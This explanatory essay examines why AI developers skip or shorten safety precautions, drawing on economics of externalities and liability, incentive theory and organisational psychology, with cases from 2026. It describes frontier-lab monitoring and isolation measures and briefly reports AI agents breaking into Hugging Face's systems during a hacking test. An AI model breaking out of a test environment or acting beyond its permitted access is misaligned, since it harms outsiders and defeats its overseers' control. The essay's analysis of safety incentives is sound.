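# Why AI companies drop safety precautions their own staff believe in, and what keeps the precautions in place

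## How can careful people make up an organisation that is not careful?

Companies that build advanced AI try to prevent harm by testing new models for dangerous abilities, running them in closed-off computing environments, monitoring what they do and sometimes holding them back. These precautions take time, use computing power or reduce revenue straight away, while the harm they guard against lies in the future and may never happen. Many people inside these companies worry about that harm and want to be careful, but their employers can still shorten, postpone or skip a precaution.

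The pattern is older than AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It concludes that people knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting on them. It also argues that people who study accidents should generally assume that those involved acted in good faith and judged as well as they could with the information they had. If so, the explanation has to come from how an organisation turns many people's judgements into one decision, since looking for careless individuals will explain little.

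### From training to release

A developer is a company that builds AI models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer makes a frontier model. Staff first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the results the developer wants. Staff typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat interface or web access, and release it to customers, sometimes after using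 it inside the company.

A model can do damage well before that last step, because staff let it write and run code while they train and test it. During a test of hacking skill in mid-2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes the incident in *Path to Astra* (2026). Companies therefore take precautions at several points between training and release. A precaution is a step taken before harm occurs to make it less likely or smaller, and six kinds matter most here.

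| Precaution | What staff do | What it costs now | What it may prevent later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Measure whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into well-protected computers | Experts' time, computing power, days before anyone can decide on release | Release of a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed |
| Isolated test environment | Run the model where it cannot reach the internet or other company systems | Engineers' time; experiments stand still while staff move them | Damage to outsiders from a test |
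| Monitoring | Run software that reads the model's reasoning and actions and raises an alarm | Computing power on every run; staff time spent on false alarms | Misbehaviour that continues because nobody sees it |
| Security | Encrypt copies of the model and limit who and what can reach them | Engineers' time; slower work for researchers | Theft of the model, or tampering with it |
| Staged release | Give the model to a small group first and widen access later | Postponed revenue; legitimate users who have to wait | Misuse on a large scale before the developer has learnt to spot it |
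| Delay | Stop training, or put off release, until safeguards are ready | Lost days; a later launch | Harm from a model that its developer cannot yet control |

OpenAI took on most of these burdens in the summer of 2026, while preparing its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety framework is its published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. On 7 August, staff determined that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability, called Critical. To find out, they combined automated tests with expert assessments. They suspected that Astra's training might have included the problems from one public test, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws.

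Isolation took more work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, its staff reviewed their experiments one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. The company also widened its monitoring. Simple detectors now check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power. For the most serious alarms, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

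OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra in stages on 3 September, with a limited set of organisations getting access first and paying customers due to follow within days. By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had added encryption for saved copies of the model and required staff to evaluate the model's behaviour before anyone could use it internally.

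The benefits of a precaution are much harder to see than its drawbacks. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company already had a suitable precaution but ran the test without it. Before the incident, a proposal to extend those safeguards to test runs would have had definite drawbacks and only a speculative benefit.

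Some precautions also have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra's hacking abilities would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A careful organisation will therefore reject some precautions. The problem arises when it rejects one for reasons that have little to do with its merits, for instance because someone raised it in the week before a launch.

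Much then depends on who decides, and the people who weigh a precaution against a launch mostly work for the company that wants the launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside checks are weak. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

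### Intention, stated aim and working goal

It helps to keep apart what staff intend, what their company says it aims at, and what the company in practice works towards.

There is direct evidence that some staff are worried. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, resigned with a warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. People who speak out may not be typical, and although Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming good faith when studying accidents, they did not test that assumption on the staff of AI companies. It is still a sensible place to start, because an explanation that works even when everyone means well does not depend on guesses about anyone's character.

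A company's stated aim appears in its mission statement, its policies and sometimes its legal documents. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI has said that it will argue for shared international methods of deciding when development should slow or stop. Statements like these commit a company to something, but a duty to balance several interests does not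 specify how much weight to give each one when a monitor and a launch need the same chips.

A company's working goal is the aim that an observer would infer from its budgets, deadlines and promotions, without reading its statements. Kroll and colleagues say that internal targets in the AI industry reward releases, growth and larger scale, while the people who review safety have no veto. They base this judgement on research on other industries and on AI, and did not measure it company by company. If they are right, each request for chips or an extra week goes to a manager whose own targets concern delivery, and who can sympathise with the request and still turn it down.

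It is hard to tell from outside what goal a company is actually working toward. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Commitments that large create a need for revenue. But safety research and monitoring run on the same chips as everything else, so the total doesn't show how the company will divide its computing power, and a company seeking investors has reasons to sound ordinary. OpenAI's two-week pause is a different kind of evidence, because the company gave up something it plainly wanted. But it paused just after an incident, when the danger was unusually easy to see.

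An organisation's stated aim can itself change. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. Fortune (2026) reported that in late 2024 the company announced $6.6 billion of new investment, which would turn into debt unless it restructured into a more conventional company. OpenAI has since changed its mission statement, and the Tufts University professor Ebrahim reads the change as evidence that it chose to give up safety for profit. The new wording is weak evidence of that on its own. The terms of the investment are stronger evidence of the company's working goal, because they attached a large penalty to keeping the old structure.

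### A warning from 2018

None of this would have surprised the founders of these companies. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a short statement of principles, that it was concerned about AI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter dates from early 2018, when OpenAI was little more than two years old and Anthropic did not yet exist. Clark (2018), testifying to the US Congress for OpenAI that April, described it as recently published.

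OpenAI followed the warning with a promise. If another project that shared its values and its concern for safety came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the Charter, OpenAI also undertook to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and investors.

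But OpenAI's Charter also contains the case for taking part in the race. OpenAI held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough, and it expected to need substantial resources. A developer that accepts this argument has a safety reason to keep up with its rivals, which can count against any precaution that would make it fall behind. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the Charter's warning and also notes that private companies ordinarily have an incentive to beat their competitors. Felstead allows that customers or regulators could make safety profitable, but thinks that fierce competition may distort the calculation.

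### A monitoring team with a launch date

Suppose that a team at an AI company tests a new frontier model by giving it long programming tasks. The team wants an automated monitor to watch every test run and halt it if the model tries to access something outside its task. The monitor would use chips that the tests also need, and someone would have to investigate every alarm, including the false ones. The team's manager, who has a launch date to meet, agrees that the monitor is a good idea, but switches it on only for the runs that look most dangerous and plans to cover the rest after the launch.

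This compromise sounds reasonable, and real developers make similar ones. Before OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026, it focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The invented manager may be right, but judging that would require knowing why the manager chose the compromise, and there are four main possible reasons.

The monitor may not seem worth the money to the company, which pays for it now, while much of the harm from a missed failure would be an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who made the decision. The manager's pay and promotion may depend on the launch, with no comparable reward for preventing a failure. The gap in coverage may be one step in a drift, in which many small decisions that each seemed reasonable gradually reduce the safety margin (the distance between how an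 organisation operates and the point at which an accident becomes likely). The gap may come to count as normal because no disaster has followed. Or the launch date may be tight because a rival is about to release a similar model.

These causes can combine. A rival's announcement may lead the company to bring the launch forward, and the manager's bonus may then depend on meeting the earlier date. If the unmonitored runs go well, people may see little reason after the launch to pay for the rest of the monitor.

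## Why does skipping a precaution look cheaper to the company?

The manager who left some test runs unmonitored had a launch date to meet. But a manager with no deadline, bonus or rival to think about could still correctly conclude that the monitor wouldn't save the company more money than it costs. That could be true even if the monitor would save society as a whole several times its price.

### What the company counts

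Because an accident may never happen, economists price the risk of one by multiplying the harm it would do by its probability. A 1% chance of a $100 million loss counts as an expected loss of $1 million. A precaution lowers the probability, so its expected benefit is the fall in probability times the harm. A company that considers only its own money will count only the harm it would pay for itself, for instance through compensation, fines, repairs or lost customers. It gains by skipping the precaution when:

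*cost of the precaution > fall in accident probability × harm × share of the harm that the company bears*

Society always bears 100% of the harm, since it includes everyone who is harmed. A company that bears 10% of the harm gains by skipping any precaution that saves society less than ten times what it costs.

The other 90% is an externality. Externalities tend to be large when an accident hurts people who have no dealings with the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. They could sue, but they would first have to work out whose model did the damage.

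### A company cannot pay more than it owns

Even if the victims win in court, the company may not have enough money to compensate them. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects the care that people and companies take. Someone who owns $30,000 would lose all of it whether they caused $30,000 of harm or $100,000. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

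In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, the harm from an accident is *L*, and the company owns *y*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. If the company owns less than *L* and is liable for any accident it causes, its expected cost is roughly *x + p(x)y*. It therefore spends less on care than is best for society, and if it owns little enough, it spends nothing. The problem is smaller where courts hold a company liable only for failing to take reasonable care, because the company can then avoid liability by taking that care.

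Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) tested this idea on oil and gas companies in Texas, where a 2001 law required them to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to limit their losses, the law should have changed their behaviour most. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, small drillers violated water-protection rules noticeably less often after the law took effect, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. Part of the improvement came from drillers leaving the market, especially those with the worst environmental records. That fits Shavell's claim that companies with little to lose take on work they should avoid.

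AI developers are much richer than small oil drillers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked which AI developers could survive paying $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet almost certainly could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout's figures date from 2025, and the largest start-ups have grown enormously since then, so more of them could survive it now. But a big enough disaster would do more damage than any company could pay for. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, even if an accident does $10 trillion in damage.

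Trout nevertheless doubts that this is the main problem with AI companies' incentives. Shavell's model leaves out future profits and everything that owners value besides money. Trout suspects that the people running OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI would act much the same even if the companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. That is only an intuition, but bankruptcy clearly can't be the whole explanation, because even a very rich company bears only a small share of the harm if its victims can't identify it or the law does not make it pay.

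### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run and produce their output. The percentage varies substantially between kinds of work. Developers also use their chips for work that the monitors don't cover, so eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the amount when it equates it with a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

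The estimate also leaves out staff time and the delay when an alarm stops an experiment. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the cost as an internal research expense. According to eWeek, the company will not pass it on directly to customers, so OpenAI has to absorb it.

The cost of safety is hard to determine in older industries too. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) notes that there are no systematic estimates of spending on workplace safety because companies generally don't track it. It gives a few examples instead. The drilling company Patterson-UTI estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, equal to 7% of its income. The aluminium producer Alcoa spent $4 million on improvements at a single plant in 1988, after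 three fatal accidents there since 1971.

### A monitor that is worth buying, but not for the company

The following example shows how a company and society can reach opposite conclusions about the same monitor. All the figures are invented except the 20%.

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on computing power for test runs, and monitoring all of them costs $10 million. The monitor cuts the yearly probability of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident would do $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear 10%, or $200 million.

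| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring per year | $0 | $10 million |
| Probability of an accident in a year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm per year, to everyone | $40 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year, to the company | $4 million | $1 million |
| Total expected cost to society | $40 million | $20 million |
| Total expected cost to the company | $4 million | $11 million |
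| Probability of three years without an accident | 94% | 98.5% |

The monitor costs $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of expected harm, but only $3 million of that harm would have fallen on the company. Buying the monitor therefore leaves society $20 million a year better off and the company $7 million worse off. A better monitor would not solve the problem, because even one that removed the risk entirely would save the company only $4 million a year. The company would gain from buying the $10 million monitor only if the company bore more than a third of the harm it prevents.

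Making the company liable for the full $2 billion would not fix this if the company owned only $500 million. It could lose no more than that, a quarter of the harm, and it would still gain by skipping the monitor.

The result also depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the monitor reduced the risk by only half a percentage point, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm, which is what it costs. A careful person who believed that estimate could reasonably decide against the monitor. When staff disagree about a monitor, they may be disagreeing about how likely an accident is, though the company has a financial reason to prefer the lower estimate.

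Experience will not settle the disagreement quickly. A manager who skips the monitor has a 94% chance of going three years without an accident, and a manager who buys it has a 98.5% chance. Both will probably have a clean record, but the one who bought the monitor will have spent $30 million more. Without the monitor, it would take 35 years for the chance of having had an accident to pass 50%.

The company's accounts also make skipping the monitor look cheaper, because they include its $10 million cost this year but not the accidents it prevents. Nobody can tell which years would have had an accident without it. Cohn and Wardlaw describe the same difficulty in ordinary workplaces, where serious accidents are so infrequent that managers find it hard to quantify the benefits of safety spending, and therefore hard to justify it to investors.

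### Do companies take less care when money is tight?

The example shows that a company could gain by skipping a precaution, but not that real companies behave this way. The best evidence comes from industries where the government collects records of workplace injuries.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) studied companies under pressure to meet profit forecasts. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's profit per share, and investors can react badly if the company falls even slightly short. The researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), mentions that eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed a forecast by one cent. A company that only just meets its forecast is therefore more likely than others to have cut costs or pushed its workers harder to do so.

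Caskey and Ozel linked US injury records from 2002 to 2011 to 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They compared companies that met their earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, with companies that missed it or beat it by more. The first group had about one reported injury for every 24 employees, compared with one for every 27 in the second. Caskey and Ozel put the difference in injury rates at roughly 12%.

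Caskey and Ozel also looked for the reasons. In the companies that barely met their forecasts, injuries rose with output per employee, as one would expect if people were working faster or longer. Injuries also rose when these companies cut discretionary spending, which managers can change most easily. They used discretionary spending as a rough substitute for safety spending because they had no direct figures for it.

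If companies weigh precautions by cost, they should also take more care when injuries cost them more, and Caskey and Ozel found signs that they do. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states where insurance for workers' injuries was expensive. Rates were also lower in companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can prevent them from winning. Where unions were strong, and could negotiate safety rules and help enforce them, injury rates were more than 6% lower. Other differences between the companies might explain part of the result, but the pattern would be hard to explain if injuries had nothing to do with cost.

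Cohn and Wardlaw asked whether companies have more injuries when they are short of money. In data on 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009, they found that injuries rose after companies took on more debt. A rise in debt relative to assets of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so it is less likely that injuries caused the debt.

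Debt might still go with some other problem, such as bad management, so they also studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut encouraged companies to bring foreign profits back to the United States.
- In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis made it difficult for companies to replace debts that were falling due.
- During the 2000s, large swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers had available for their other businesses.

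In all three cases, injury rates fell when companies gained cash or rose when they lost it, compared with similar workplaces that the event had not affected. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test included only 150 affected workplaces, and the workplaces in the crisis test differed in industry and earlier injury trends. But a hidden difference could explain the results only if it produced the same pattern in all three tests.

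These results suggest that a company short of cash may reject a precaution that would eventually pay for itself, because it needs the money now. The simple cost comparison leaves this out. Safety managers told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle to their work. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, on a decision not to replace a worn valve while the company was under pressure to cut costs.

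Whether companies become safer as they become richer depends on where the money comes from. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied US metal mines over three decades. When the world price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its rate of injuries and illnesses rose by 0.15%. Violations of safety and health rules rose by 0.13%, including more that inspectors attributed to the employer's negligence or wilful acts. A higher price brings in cash, but it also makes each hour of production more valuable, so stopping work for training or repairs costs more.

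To separate these two effects, Charles and colleagues studied mines whose owners also had another mine producing a different metal. When the price of that other metal rose, the owner had more cash to share out, but an hour of production at the first mine was worth no more than before. Injuries at the first mine fell. Both effects may apply to AI developers during a boom. They have more money for monitoring, but the chips that run the monitors could also earn more in other uses.

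All of this evidence is about injuries to a company's own workers, which happen every year and which the company partly pays for. A serious AI accident would be rarer and could mostly hurt outsiders, so the temptation to skip precautions should be stronger, but we can't tell from injury records how much stronger. Pollution is a closer comparison, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. *Meet, beat, and pollute* (Thomas and colleagues, 2022) found that US companies released 15% more toxic substances when they were under pressure to meet a forecast, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

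### When does safety pay?

The main counterargument is that accidents are bad for business, so a self-interested company will try to prevent them. Cohn and Wardlaw found some support for this. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% fall in its market value, and they estimate that each extra injury cost the company about $99,000. Companies with dangerous workplaces may have to offer higher wages, and they lose working time when people get hurt. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that bad management may cause both more injuries and lower values. But if their estimate is even roughly right, some companies were losing money by cutting safety, which externalities alone would not explain.

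Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers may overlook these costs. A company with many injuries may find it harder to recruit later, but it has to meet its profit forecast this quarter. Analysts may help to correct this. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* presents evidence that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts can therefore press a company to cut costs and also make it harder to hide the consequences.

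Customers can reward safety too, if they notice the difference. AI models sometimes state invented facts as true, which makes businesses reluctant to use them for important work. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so Trout expects developers to spend heavily on it. Trout argues that markets encourage companies to prevent frequent accidents that harm their customers. Markets do much less to encourage precautions against rare catastrophes, because a developer cannot count on winning business by preventing something that would probably not have happened anyway.

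The monitor in the example mostly protects outsiders from a rare accident, so customers would give the company little reason to buy it. It could still pay for itself if an accident did enough damage to the company's own business. Suppose the company bore $200 million of the original harm and lost another $500 million because it had to halt its research and postpone a launch. An accident would then cost it $700 million, and the monitor would save it an expected $10.5 million a year for $10 million. Such losses are plausible, since OpenAI halted some of its research after the Hugging Face incident, but they can affect the decision only if a manager thinks of them before the first accident.

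## How do pay, targets and promotion change what careful staff do?

Suppose the company decides to fund the monitor after all. Somebody still has to build it, adjust it and investigate its alarms, and the people who could do that also have a launch to prepare. How they divide their time depends partly on which work the company rewards, and it can reward only the work it can see.

### Rewards for work that is easy to measure

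A launch can be measured by its date, users and revenue. Checking a test environment for holes is harder to measure, because it leaves little trace and success means that nothing goes wrong. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewards affect people who are responsible for both easily measured work and work that is hard to measure.

One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents predicted that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina even gave students answers to the test questions to improve her own performance rating.

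Economists had mostly treated rewards as a way to get more effort out of people. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that rewards also direct attention. If two tasks compete for the same hours, a higher reward for one makes each hour on the other cost the worker more. Their model assumes that:

- the worker decides how to divide effort between the tasks, and finds effort unpleasant only beyond a certain total;
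- the employer has an imperfect measure of the results of some tasks and no measure at all for others;
- pay consists of a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each unit of measured results;
- the worker dislikes unpredictable pay, while the employer does not mind risk.

The worker's payoff is then *αm + β − C − ½rα²σ²*, where *m* is the expected measured result, *α* is the rate of pay for it, *β* is the fixed sum and *C* is the burden of the total effort on the worker. The last term is the burden of unpredictable pay, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk (*r*) and the noise in the measure (*σ²*). Work that the employer cannot measure adds to *C* but not to *m*.

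In some jobs, the employer gets nothing of value if the worker completely neglects a task that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract for such a job is a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task, even if the worker does not mind risk. With any reward, the worker can earn more by moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, at no extra effort, and so moves every hour. With a fixed wage, the worker puts in only as much effort as is pleasant, so the employer loses some effort. But the employer gets the right mix of work, because the worker has no reason to refuse the split the employer asks for.

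Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can easily tell whether the work finished on time, but not whether the builder rushed the details to do it.

Usually the worker will not abandon the unmeasured task altogether. For such cases Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a formula for the best rate of reward. If the worker does not mind risk, and the two tasks are shipping and precautions, it comes to:

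*best reward for an hour of shipping = value of that hour to the employer − (value of an hour of precautions × hours of precautions lost)*

If an hour of either task is worth $100 to the company, and each extra hour of shipping takes half an hour away from precautions, the company should offer $50 for an hour of shipping. If the extra hour displaced a full hour of precautions, the company should offer nothing. The formula also covers tasks that help each other. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to launch, and in those cases a reward for shipping does less damage and may even help.

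An employer counts only the part of the harm that it bears, so the reward for shipping that suits it best can be too high for society. If an hour of precautions is worth $100 to society but only $10 to the company, the company's best reward for shipping is $95. It would be $50 if the company counted the full $100. Some companies reward launches too strongly because they have not noticed what their staff neglect as a result, while others may have noticed and not mind.

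### The same engineer under three rewards

A simplified version shows how much a reward can change behaviour without changing anyone's values. An engineer works 50 hours a week and divides them between shipping a model and precautions. Each hour of shipping brings a reward *b*, which may be a bonus, a better chance of promotion or praise from a manager. The engineer also cares about safety, with a strength *v*. The first hours of precautions matter most and each further hour adds less, which a logarithm can represent. If *t* is the number of hours spent on precautions, the engineer maximises:

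*b(50 − t) + v ln t*

For each extra hour spent on precautions, the engineer loses *b* in reward and gains about *v/t* in satisfaction. The engineer keeps adding hours until the loss equals the gain, which happens when *t = v/b*.

| Reward for an hour of shipping (*b*) | Concern for safety (*v*) | Hours on precautions | Hours on shipping | Concern needed to keep precautions at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
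| 1 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 80 |

The engineer in the last row cares as much about safety as the engineer in the first, but does a quarter of the safety work. A colleague who saw only the timesheets might conclude that the engineer had stopped caring. If the company quadruples its reward for shipping, it needs staff who care four times as much to maintain the same level of precautions.

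The exact numbers depend on the choice of a logarithm, and another curve would give a larger or smaller fall. The example also assumes fixed hours, though the engineer could work longer. With no reward for shipping, this engineer would spend all their time on precautions, so *b* has to include the ordinary satisfaction of releasing something that people use. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, a worker on a fixed wage will follow instructions about how to divide the time.

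Some pay and employment patterns in real workplaces fit the theory but do not test it directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that people who run a fast-food restaurant as a franchise keep at least 90% of its sales revenue, while managers of similar restaurants that the chain owns typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. A strong sales bonus could lead those managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where it was hard to measure what each person had sold. Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were more common in companies that barely met their profit forecasts is closer to the case of a neglected precaution, though the target was for the whole company. Outsiders do not know how large *b* is at AI developers, because they cannot see how much a launch counts towards a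 promotion.

### When staff stop seeing a safety decision

The engineer in the example knows what the reward displaces. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argued in *Ethical Fading* that people often don't, because a decision's other features draw their attention away from its ethical side. They identified four things that help people deceive themselves this way: euphemisms, a series of small steps, mistakes about what caused a harm, and the limits of one's own point of view. They concluded that ethics training would achieve little if it ignored self-deception.

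The manager with the monitor could easily make this mistake. "Should we run these tests with nobody watching?" is plainly a question about safety, but a week before the launch, the same decision may come up as "Do we have enough chips to finish by Friday?"

According to *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019), people predict before a decision that they will act on their principles, think about what is practical while making it, and afterwards remember having acted more in line with their principles than they did. If that is right, a manager's promise before a launch and account after it are poor evidence of what the manager did in between, even if both are sincere.

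The experiments behind this idea mostly concern lying. In one that Rees and colleagues discuss, negotiators who could win $100 were more likely to misrepresent their information than those who could win $1. The result doesn't show whether they failed to notice the ethical issue or decided that $100 was worth a lie. Rees and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have usually interpreted such lying as deliberate, and offer ethical fading as another possible explanation.

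In a more telling experiment, negotiators who stood to lose something lied more than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure. If they had lied after weighing the pros and cons, extra time should have made little difference. Any team that is running late also faces both a threatened loss and a deadline. But the negotiation exercise was short, so its result may not apply to an engineer who has months to think about a safeguard and colleagues to discuss it with.

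Money can also change how people see a decision. *Stumbling into Bad Behavior*, an article by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, describes an experiment in which participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced no fine. The fine apparently led them to treat an ethical question as a financial one. Companies that tie pay to safety could see the same effect.

### Who speaks up

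Someone who notices a missing precaution has to tell a person who can act, but may assume that a colleague already has. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear it. Those students were strangers with no assigned duties, but a company can decide who should respond. Holmstrom and Milgrom made a similar recommendation based on their theory of rewards, which was to make one person responsible for each task. Before a frontier model comes out, testers, security staff, an advisory group and company leaders may all review it, and each can believe that someone else has checked the monitor.

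Staff may also keep quiet because the person they need to tell decides whether they get promoted. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. One of the most common reasons was fear of being seen as negative and damaging relationships they valued. The sample is small, but the fear is easy to understand. Someone who raises a problem just before a launch is sure to lose some goodwill, and the benefit of speaking up, like that of the precaution itself, is uncertain.

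From at least 2019, OpenAI also required departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which were often most of what they had earned there. The practice became public in May 2024, after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave details to the journalist Kelsey Piper. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

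In 2026, by contrast, many staff have spoken openly. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. So fear of superiors does not silence everyone. But these statements were about the technology and the industry, and it may be easier to warn the public about extinction than to tell a manager that a launch should be delayed.

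Dismissing someone for breaking secrecy rules could make other staff less willing to put a concern in writing, even if the dismissal is justified. Companies have good reasons to punish leaks, particularly of security secrets. The blog post *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. There is no evidence on whether these dismissals discouraged other staff.

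### Who stays

Rewards can also change who works at a company. Schneider (1987) proposed that organisations attract people who resemble those already there, hire the ones who fit, and lose the ones who don't. Over time the staff become more alike, and those who remain set the norm for newcomers.

Staff turnover can reduce the time spent on precautions even if nobody changes their mind and the rewards stay the same. Suppose ten engineers each get a reward of 2 for an hour of shipping. Five have a concern for safety of 40 and five have a concern of 10, so by the formula above they spend an average of 12.5 hours a week on precautions. If three of the more concerned engineers leave and the company replaces them with people whose concern is 10, the average falls to 8 hours.

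Evidence for the theory is mixed. *Do People Make the Place*, an early test, compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations but chose different ones. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which gave the theory only weak support. Later research has found better evidence that people within an organisation become more alike. However, a company's staff could easily become more alike in personality without any change in their concern for safety.

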